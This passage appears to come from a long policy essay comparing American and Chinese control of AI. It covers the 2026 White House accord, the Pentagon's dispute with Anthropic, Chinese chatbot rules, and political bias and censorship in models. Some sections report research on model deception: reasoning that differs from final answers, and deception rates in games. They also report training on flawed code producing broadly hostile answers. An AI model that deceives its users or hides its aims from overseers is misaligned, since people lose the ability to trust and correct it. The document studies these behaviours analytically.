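The safest limits would therefore take effect before a president had such a system. Congress could require several people from different branches to approve its most dangerous uses, or forbid any version that obeys a single person. AI companies could refuse to build such a version, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests the government might punish them for refusing.

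### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and each put a board committee in charge of these measures. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). It sets no common testing method and does not include a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

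None of these commitments limits what a president may do with AI. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model that hacked a governor's office on the government's orders would not violate this commitment, because the hack would be intended. The audits could still help indirectly, because an outside auditor who examined a model closely might discover that somebody had secretly trained it to serve one person. The auditor would need to look for this and have access to the versions built for the government.

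Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do.

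There are innocent reasons for this arrangement, since any government would want one group to coordinate its AI policy and the head of intelligence knows a good deal about foreign threats. But Clayton also oversees the agencies that would have the most use for AI surveillance, and the Force has no members from Congress or the courts. In June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House may therefore have access to the most powerful new systems before Congress or the public knows what they can do. Starting in January, a Democratic Congress could demand the same access.

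### Elections before the lead becomes permanent

Defenders of the American system can accept all of this and still say that American voters can remove a president, whereas Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out. American voters have just removed the president's majority in Congress. A president who misused AI would have to leave office unless the misuse had already made it possible to stay, and the next president could dismantle the AI system or put new limits on it.

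The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. If AI becomes decisive after that, voters will already have chosen the president who controls it. If it becomes decisive earlier, which Anthropic's forecast for 2028 makes possible, Trump would control it, and only Congress could remove him. Conviction in an impeachment trial requires 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so 54 Democrats would need 13 Republicans to join them.

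The length of the transition matters as much as its date. If five years passed between the first AI that could seriously threaten the constitution and an AI that nobody could resist, that period would include at least one presidential election and two congressional ones. A six-month transition that could begin at any time would have about a one in eight chance of including a presidential election, and even then the new president might take office too late. Voters would also need to know what was happening, which is difficult when companies keep their best models secret for months. Anyone who relies on elections to keep American AI power in check therefore has a strong reason to want AI to advance more slowly.

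Regular elections may also encourage parties to limit what the government can do with AI, because a party that expects to lose power some day knows its opponents will inherit whatever it builds. Republicans could fear a Democratic president with this technology as much as Democrats fear Trump. After the midterms, each party controls part of the federal government and neither can be sure of winning in 2028, so they may never have a better reason to agree on such limits.

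## Political values in Chinese and American AI models

The Chinese government regulates what every public chatbot in the country may say. The US government has no such law, but it buys a lot of AI, and since 2025 it has used its contracts to influence what models say and what officials may do with them. These demands are good evidence of what each government wants from AI. The models' answers are weaker evidence because companies and training data shape them too.

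### China's question banks

In July 2023 seven Chinese agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI. They require any company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The party's official list of twelve such values includes democracy and freedom, so the measures' specific prohibitions show more clearly what the government wants from a model. A model must not produce anything that incites people to subvert state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. The measures also ban obscenity, ethnic hatred and discrimination, which many other governments would also oppose. A company that finds forbidden output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The measures exempt research, a company's internal use and services offered only abroad.

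If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard in revised form in November 2025, explains how companies should prepare. The 2024 text tells them to write three banks of questions and test the model on samples:

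| Question bank | Minimum size | Result the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so to pass, a company has to teach its model acceptable answers rather than make it refuse everything political. The standard also tells developers to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also questioning companies' models directly.

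### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order cites as an example of bias a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures. Google's Gemini did this in 2024, and Google apologised.

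A government can reasonably require its software to be neutral, but the order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which its author campaigned against. An official could use the order's wording to penalise a model for an accurate answer about racial discrimination.

The White House budget office published guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts, ask companies for documents such as their usage policies, and give employees a way to report bad answers. The guidance contains no question bank or required refusal rate. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system. The company can still sell the same model to everybody else, and the order advises the government to hesitate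 to regulate models in the private market.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

Republicans say the Biden administration pressed AI companies too. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with that administration about censoring AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that Biden's officials told him they wanted only a few large AI companies, under close government control. The public record shows milder pressure. In July 2023 seven companies signed voluntary commitments that included research on bias, and an October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Neither required particular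 answers to political questions. There is stronger evidence of pressure on social media companies. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid, including jokes.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The most serious American dispute was over what a model may do. This account relies mostly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of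 enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without people in control.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he might treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

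Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic a hostile party in his memorandum, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

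The Pentagon reasonably argues that an army cannot depend on software whose maker reserves a say over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to Trump, argues that the court gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying another model, as Hegseth had told Amodei it could, and the dispute was over whether it could also punish Anthropic.

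### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Lin blocked the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

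On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority decided that it did not require malice. They thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not change the model after delivery. They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

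The two courts interpreted some of the same facts differently. The Washington majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin explained that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

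On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction protects the company from the broader ban.

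If the Washington ruling stands, it could affect far more than one company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk. A developer that trained its model to refuse mass surveillance would seem more likely to be excluded, since the refusal would limit what the government can do.

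### Reach, penalties and the right to refuse

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All generative AI services for the public on the mainland | Language models that federal agencies buy, and in Anthropic's case defence contractors' dealings too |
| Penalty | Regulators can refuse registration or suspend the service | A company can lose contracts, pay removal costs or face exclusion from defence work |
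| Refusing and suing | No publicly known lawsuit by an AI company against the content rules | Anthropic refused and sued twice, winning once and losing once |

A Chinese company can sue a government agency in principle, but the judges work under the party's leadership, and a company that relies on the Chinese market would lose its main business while it waited for a ruling. Anthropic, by contrast, kept selling Claude to the public throughout the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting it. Alibaba's engineers seem unlikely to file a brief against the Chinese army.

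But one company's right to refuse only weakly limits a government. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. To stop a president who wanted mass surveillance, every company with a good enough model would have to refuse, or the law would have to forbid it.

### Party narratives in Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. According to iHLS, its September 2025 study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using 190 questions on politically sensitive subjects. For each question, CAISI listed several of the party's talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of these points that its answers agree with.

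NIST found that the DeepSeek models it tested echoed misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese on this measure, while the American models scored 2 to 3%. In a later test with more questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and was only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. NIST's CAISI warns that scores from the two tests are not directly comparable.

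The government that ordered these tests wants America to win. Trump's AI plan called for checking Chinese models for state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. The questions test only for Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated Washington's official line on everything would score very well. Just Security, in an article calling for restrictions on Chinese models, describes CAISI's reports as finding "deep ideological alignment" with the party. That is a strong description of a model that agrees with one talking point in twenty when it answers in English, though it fits the Chinese answers better.

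In a peer-reviewed 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time, compared with 0 to 3% for the Western ones. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and sometimes disputed the question's premise, left out key facts or contained false information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

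Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, unlike users who are told about an invented scientist. The invention could still be an ordinary error by a model whose developers had removed Liu from its training data. The questions were about subjects that Beijing censors, so these refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a Chinese model would refuse an ordinary user. But the effects extend beyond those subjects. CEIAS also describes a 2025 study that found party slogans in DeepSeek's answers to questions about culture, and Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that three European assessments found controls on subjects well outside China's domestic politics.

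### What happened on 4 June 1989

Models can differ even when they all answer a question. In 2025 the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, asked five chatbots in English and Chinese what happened on 4 June 1989, the day Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Answering in Chinese, OpenAI's ChatGPT called the event a massacre. DeepSeek called it the "June 4th Incident", a neutral label that fits Beijing's preference for saying as little as possible about it.

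But Microsoft's Copilot, an American product, used the same label as DeepSeek. Copilot probably picked up the phrase from its frequent use in Chinese text, which is partly due to censors removing the alternatives. So the party can influence American models by controlling what people write in Chinese, without controlling any American company.

### Leanings by country of origin

Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University and elsewhere tested models for political leanings without asking directly for opinions, which many models would decline to give. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, they had 19 models describe nearly 4,000 political figures in six languages, then asked each model whether its own description was favourable.

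Western models tended to describe people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism more favourably, while Chinese models were more favourable to supporters of a centrally run economy and national traditions. Models also described Chinese figures more favourably when questioned in Chinese. There were large differences among American models too. Google's Gemini favoured progressives much more than xAI's Grok did.

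In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the models as left of centre. This supports part of Trump's complaint, but it is also evidence that the American government does not decide the political views that American chatbots express, since the lean persisted under a Republican president who openly objected to it.

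A company's owner may have more influence. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. Anyone who worries about a few people controlling what everybody hears has reason to worry about American companies as well as the Chinese state.

### The price of a life

The strangest results concern how models value people from different countries. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another. *Utility Engineering*, their 2025 paper, treats each choice as a noisy sign of how much the model values the two outcomes. For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

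*value of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b*

The logarithm means each additional life adds less value than the one before. The numbers of lives at which two nationalities' curves reach the same value give an exchange rate between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

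Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned whether such preferences are real. In 2025 they found that GPT-4o mostly stopped preferring one country's people to another's when it could answer that it was indifferent. The model would therefore probably not let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. A slight preference might still matter in a system that had to allocate scarce medicine and could not choose indifference.

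Either way, no American official asked for GPT-4o's ranking. It is close to the opposite of "America First".

### Whether a chatbot predicts a government

A government with decisive AI power would probably not rule through a model like the one it lets the public use. The Pentagon already uses a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Chinese Communist Party analysts would need a model that can discuss protests, and systems for the police, some of which China already has, can be as uncensored as their users want. This weakens the crudest argument from chatbots to governments, which is that a world run by Chinese AI would be less honest than one run by American AI because DeepSeek gives false answers about Tiananmen and Claude does not.

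The rules behind the chatbots are better evidence. The Chinese government makes 95% refusal a condition of doing business, which shows that it wants to control what its people learn. It would presumably want this more if AI supplied most of what they learned. The American order on woke AI shows that the president wants to influence AI's politics, but he has so far limited himself to what the government buys. These differences match the two governments' records on newspapers and the internet, such as China's blocking of foreign news sites, so they add less new evidence than they seem to.

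A model's values might matter a great deal if AI replaces the officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, because a model that refused the same orders would restore some of the lost protection. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

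An American company can safely publish such a rule, but a Chinese company could not if the rule applied to the party. Even so, a government that can choose its supplier will tend to end up with a model that obeys it. Claude's principles are therefore a reason to prefer America only if American law protects companies that insist on them or requires the government to use models with similar limits.

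### Removing the censorship

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so people outside China can change them. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that Beijing censors, collected 40,000 questions about them in several languages, and trained the model on factual, carefully reasoned answers that they wrote. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered the sensitive questions and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

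The censorship can return after retraining, though. Later that year, Can Rager and colleagues tested a copy of R1 1776 that had been compressed to use less memory, using a program that searches for subjects a model avoids. The copy gave refusals in line with the party's views, although the full version answered freely. Compression slightly alters a model's parameters, which in this case seems to have undone some of the retraining.

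Developers may not even need to target censorship to remove it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how researchers asked a DeepSeek model about the camps for Uyghurs, and it claimed there was no evidence that they existed. A model distilled from it apparently did not inherit all of its political positions, and answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

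Retraining makes Chinese censorship a smaller problem for a competent foreign company than CAISI's scores suggest. It helps less for people who use an unmodified app, and a company in China could not lawfully offer R1 1776 to the public. It would not help if the party kept its strongest models closed. Retraining can also add political bias, so a foreign government could take an American open-weight model and teach it to praise the president.

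### Censorship and deception

Some people fear that political censorship also makes Chinese models harder to control. A model rewarded for telling false stories about Tiananmen may learn to lie well and could later use that skill to hide its aims from the people who run it. If this were right, a Chinese lead would carry a greater risk of humans losing control of AI.

In 2025, Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara asked DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive questions and compared its final answers with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The reasoning often contained sensitive information that the final answer left out or reworded.

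However, withholding information is not always deceptive. American models refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine, and people don't generally consider this lying. Similarly, a model that openly declines to discuss Tiananmen is not being deceptive, but one that denies that anything happened there is.

The few tests that compare deception across countries do not support the fear that Chinese models are more deceptive. In one comparison of open models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while OpenAI's two open models had rates of 47% and 59%. In LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the most skilled deceiver, followed by GPT-4o, and every Chinese model was less skilled. These results are only partly reassuring because the LieCraft models are old, greater capability alone may make a model better at deceiving, and none of the tests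 separates the effect of censorship from other differences between companies' models.

Research on AI training gives a reason to keep looking. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It did not do so when the training examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a class. The model seems to have learned a broad lesson about what sort of assistant it was, and the lesson depended on why it was writing bad code.

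Censorship might work the same way. A model that learned to follow Chinese law on a list of subjects could stay honest about everything else, while one that learned to mislead its users could mislead them in other work too. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same open-weight model, one to openly decline questions about Tiananmen and the other to answer them falsely, then comparing how often each lies about its own mistakes.

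## Whether China would spread its system abroad

To spread its form of government abroad, the Chinese Communist Party would have to conquer other countries or help their rulers govern as it does. Censored chatbots would not be nearly enough. The Party's record since 1949 contains some evidence of both conquest and such help, though less than many Americans assume.

### Wars and borders

China sent troops into Korea in 1950 as American-led forces approached the Chinese frontier, fought India for a month in 1962, clashed with the Soviet Union in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. It soon withdrew from most of the ground it had taken in India and Vietnam. But it kept Tibet, which its troops entered in 1950 and the party has ruled ever since. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, though at least 24 Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a border brawl in the Himalayas in 2020.

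China has settled many of its border disputes by compromise. *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), by the MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, counts 23 territorial disputes and finds that China offered compromises in 17 of them and used force in six. China has one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, and its navy also uses a Cambodian base at Ream that China paid to expand. Its only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea.

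Mao's government did try to spread its system. In the 1960s and 1970s it armed and trained communist guerrillas in Burma, Thailand and Malaysia, and it was the main foreign backer of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Deng Xiaoping wound most of this down because he wanted trade and good relations with the governments the guerrillas were fighting. China was much weaker when it exported revolution than it is now, so weakness cannot fully explain its later restraint.

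### Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea

Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it would not call taking the island spreading its system abroad, but the effect on Taiwan's 23 million people, who have elected their own presidents since 1996, would be much the same. A 2005 Chinese law authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted, and since 2022 China's armed forces have repeatedly practised surrounding the island. Beijing used to offer Taiwan the same formula as Hong Kong, "one country, two systems". After imposing the security law on Hong Kong in 2020, it rewrote the city's election rules so that only candidates it considers patriots can stand.

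China claims rights over waters in the South China Sea close to the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia. The Philippines challenged these claims before an international tribunal, which rejected most of their legal basis in 2016. China ignored the ruling. It has turned reefs into military bases, and its coast guard fires water cannon at Philippine boats. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

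### Critics and pupils in other countries

The party also tries to control what people outside China say about it. Hong Kong's security law applies to anyone anywhere, and since 2023 the city's police have offered rewards of up to HK$1 million, about US$128,000, for activists living in countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States. In 2022 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders reported more than 100 unofficial Chinese police stations in 53 countries. Beijing said volunteers ran them to help citizens renew documents, but a New York man pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting as an illegal Chinese agent by helping run one in Manhattan.

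China also puts pressure on foreign governments. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid, China restricted imports of Australian wine, barley and other goods. Its embassy then gave reporters a list of 14 grievances, which included hostile news coverage and public funding for a think tank critical of China. Australia did not give way, and by the end of 2024 China had lifted nearly all the restrictions. Beijing wanted Australians to criticize China less, but its list did not include a demand that they give up elections.

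China comes closest to promoting its system abroad when it trains foreign officials. The Chinese Communist Party paid about $40 million for a leadership school in Tanzania, which opened in 2022 and serves the ruling parties of six southern African countries. Axios and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported in 2023 that Chinese teachers there taught that a ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. That is an export of the Chinese system, even though Beijing says it doesn't ask other countries to copy it. The training hasn't obviously worked. South Africa's African National Congress, one of the six parties, lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 and accepted a coalition.

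### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who studied facial recognition and protest inside China, have also studied who buys such technology abroad. Their 2025 paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, uses a dataset of 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with the sources for a Carnegie Endowment report, searched company websites and the news for more, and checked each deal by hand. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and American companies had 211 with 57 countries.

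| Average deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy about twice as much surveillance AI in total as autocracies, but they are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues allowed for this by comparing surveillance AI with trade in products such as robots and drones, and by controlling for wealth and distance. After these adjustments, autocracies and weak democracies were about 3 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from any given country. The difference was 22 points for Chinese sellers and roughly zero for American sellers. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. Nor did three American companies stopping some sales of this kind, because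 China's sales already went disproportionately to autocracies before the first company stopped in 2018.

The timing of the purchases suggests that some buyers wanted surveillance AI to help them deal with unrest. An autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese seller in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. Unrest had no such effect on purchases of American surveillance AI or of other advanced Chinese products, or on what mature democracies bought from China. But the estimate is imprecise, and the simplest version narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The measure of unrest also includes news reports of police arresting activists, so it may sometimes count a crackdown as unrest.

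In the 46 autocracies and weak democracies with enough data, elections became less fair where governments had bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Of the 21 countries that bought the most in such years, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance could easily account for that difference. Elections also tended to become less fair where these governments had bought American systems during unrest, though the evidence for this is noisier. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline. A ruler who is tightening control may buy cameras and harass the opposition as part of the same effort.

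Zambia shows that the effort can fail. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Two years later Zambia's opposition won the presidency.

### Whether infrastructure carries values

In 2019 Huawei proposed a new basic protocol for the internet, called New IP, to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The Financial Times reported that New IP would have built-in tracking and a command for cutting off communications, and many people in the West took the proposal as proof that China wanted to rebuild the internet for dictators. Several governments objected, and the proposal failed.

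In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, Mueller and Yoo (2023) doubt that this was the purpose. China already controls its internet very effectively without a new protocol, by licensing providers, routing foreign traffic through state-run gateways, making companies liable for what their users post, and requiring real names. The agency also works by consensus and cannot make anyone adopt a standard. Mueller and Yoo think it equally plausible that Huawei wanted business, since Chinese industrial policy was promoting the same network features for uses such as automated factories. They concede that New IP's security features raised legitimate concerns, and that an internet designed in Beijing from scratch might well be repressive.

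They also argue, in a passage that ChinAI quotes, that Chinese-style networks should not increase repression "among governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism". This fits the trade data for mature democracies, since Beraja and colleagues found no democratic decline in those that bought Chinese surveillance AI. The effect is less certain in a weak democracy with an ambitious president, which has not quite embraced authoritarianism. The trade study groups such countries with dictatorships, so it cannot show whether a cheap surveillance system might push one of them into authoritarianism.

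Foreign demand matters as much as Chinese supply in spreading China's system. The legal scholars Erie and Streinz use the term "Beijing Effect" for Chinese selling combined with local demand, in which governments of poorer countries ask for Chinese-built systems and imitate Chinese data rules because they want control of their own data. Asia Society's *Determining the Future of the Internet* describes Xi as intent on making "internet sovereignty", each state's right to control its own network, a global norm. Both accounts can be right, because Beijing can promote each government's right to censor as it likes without having to persuade any government to do so.

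### Chinese models on foreign computers

Open-weight models have spread much faster than surveillance systems. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Chinese downloads had trailed American ones until summer 2025. In February 2026, about 70% of newly adapted models were based on Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has been adapted into more than 100,000 models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission.

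Singapore's national AI programme relies on China's Qwen models, and Huawei distributes DeepSeek's models across Africa, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

Downloads are a crude measure of influence. Automated software tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank might download a large one once and use it for years. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the text that went through the most popular open models in January 2026. That figure excludes closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

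A downloaded model also gives Beijing less leverage than a surveillance contract does. A country that has downloaded one can keep running it after a quarrel with China, and can retrain it. If it built its public services on Qwen, it might still worry about losing access to later versions, and few of its officials would check the model's answers about Taiwan. China could therefore influence what people think of it through these models, but they are a weak way to spread one-party rule.

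### Three views of China's aims

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, draws on party documents and leaders' speeches in *The Long Game* (2021) to argue that the Chinese Communist Party has a plan to displace America. In his account, China changed its strategy each time its leaders changed their view of how strong America was. It began by quietly blunting American power in Asia after the Cold War, started building its own regional order after the 2008 financial crisis, and turned to the wider world after 2016, when Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Trump's election made the West look weak.

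Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on China, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher share Doshi's general picture but find it too mild. They wrote in *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* that the Chinese Communist Party was underwriting proxy wars to undermine the United States. Chinese trade has certainly helped Russia keep fighting in Ukraine, but that is different from starting a war by proxy, because Russia started the war.

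Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, took a middle position in her 2019 essay *A World Safe for Autocracy?* She argued that Beijing wants a world in which its own autocracy is safe, but is not trying to make other countries autocratic. It therefore resists outside pressure over human rights and deals with whoever is in power. This still helps dictators, who gain a rich customer and a supplier that sells them equipment without asking questions.

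Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) see China's aims as narrower still. In *What Does China Want?*, they analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that China is a status quo power that cares about its borders, sovereignty and trade, and worries more about trouble at home than about expansion. Most of its concerns go back to the Qing dynasty, which ended in 1912, and they have not grown with its power. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the speeches may be insincere, but argue that the speeches at least show what the party wants its own people to believe. A Pekingnology newsletter article defending the study, also titled *What Does China Want?*, adds that a government that teaches schoolchildren that its intentions are peaceful will suffer politically if it visibly abandons those intentions.

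Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replied that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe. One reader of Pekingnology similarly argued from history that countries rarely announce that they intend to dominate others. Imperial Japan, for example, talked about a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West.

Word counts can mislead. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of letters answering the study, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall warn that searches for "the United States" miss the euphemisms Beijing uses when it attacks America. Xi's Shanghai speech used such euphemisms. A rare statement can also matter more than a frequent one. In January 2013 Xi told senior officials that China must lay the foundation for a future in which it would have "the dominant position" over capitalism. The party did not publish the passage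 until 2019.

### Hiding, biding and the evidence

A patient, ambitious country would show restraint while it was weak, just as a peaceful one would. Probability can show how little such restraint proves:

*new odds = old odds × P(conduct if its aims are limited) ÷ P(conduct if it is biding its time)*

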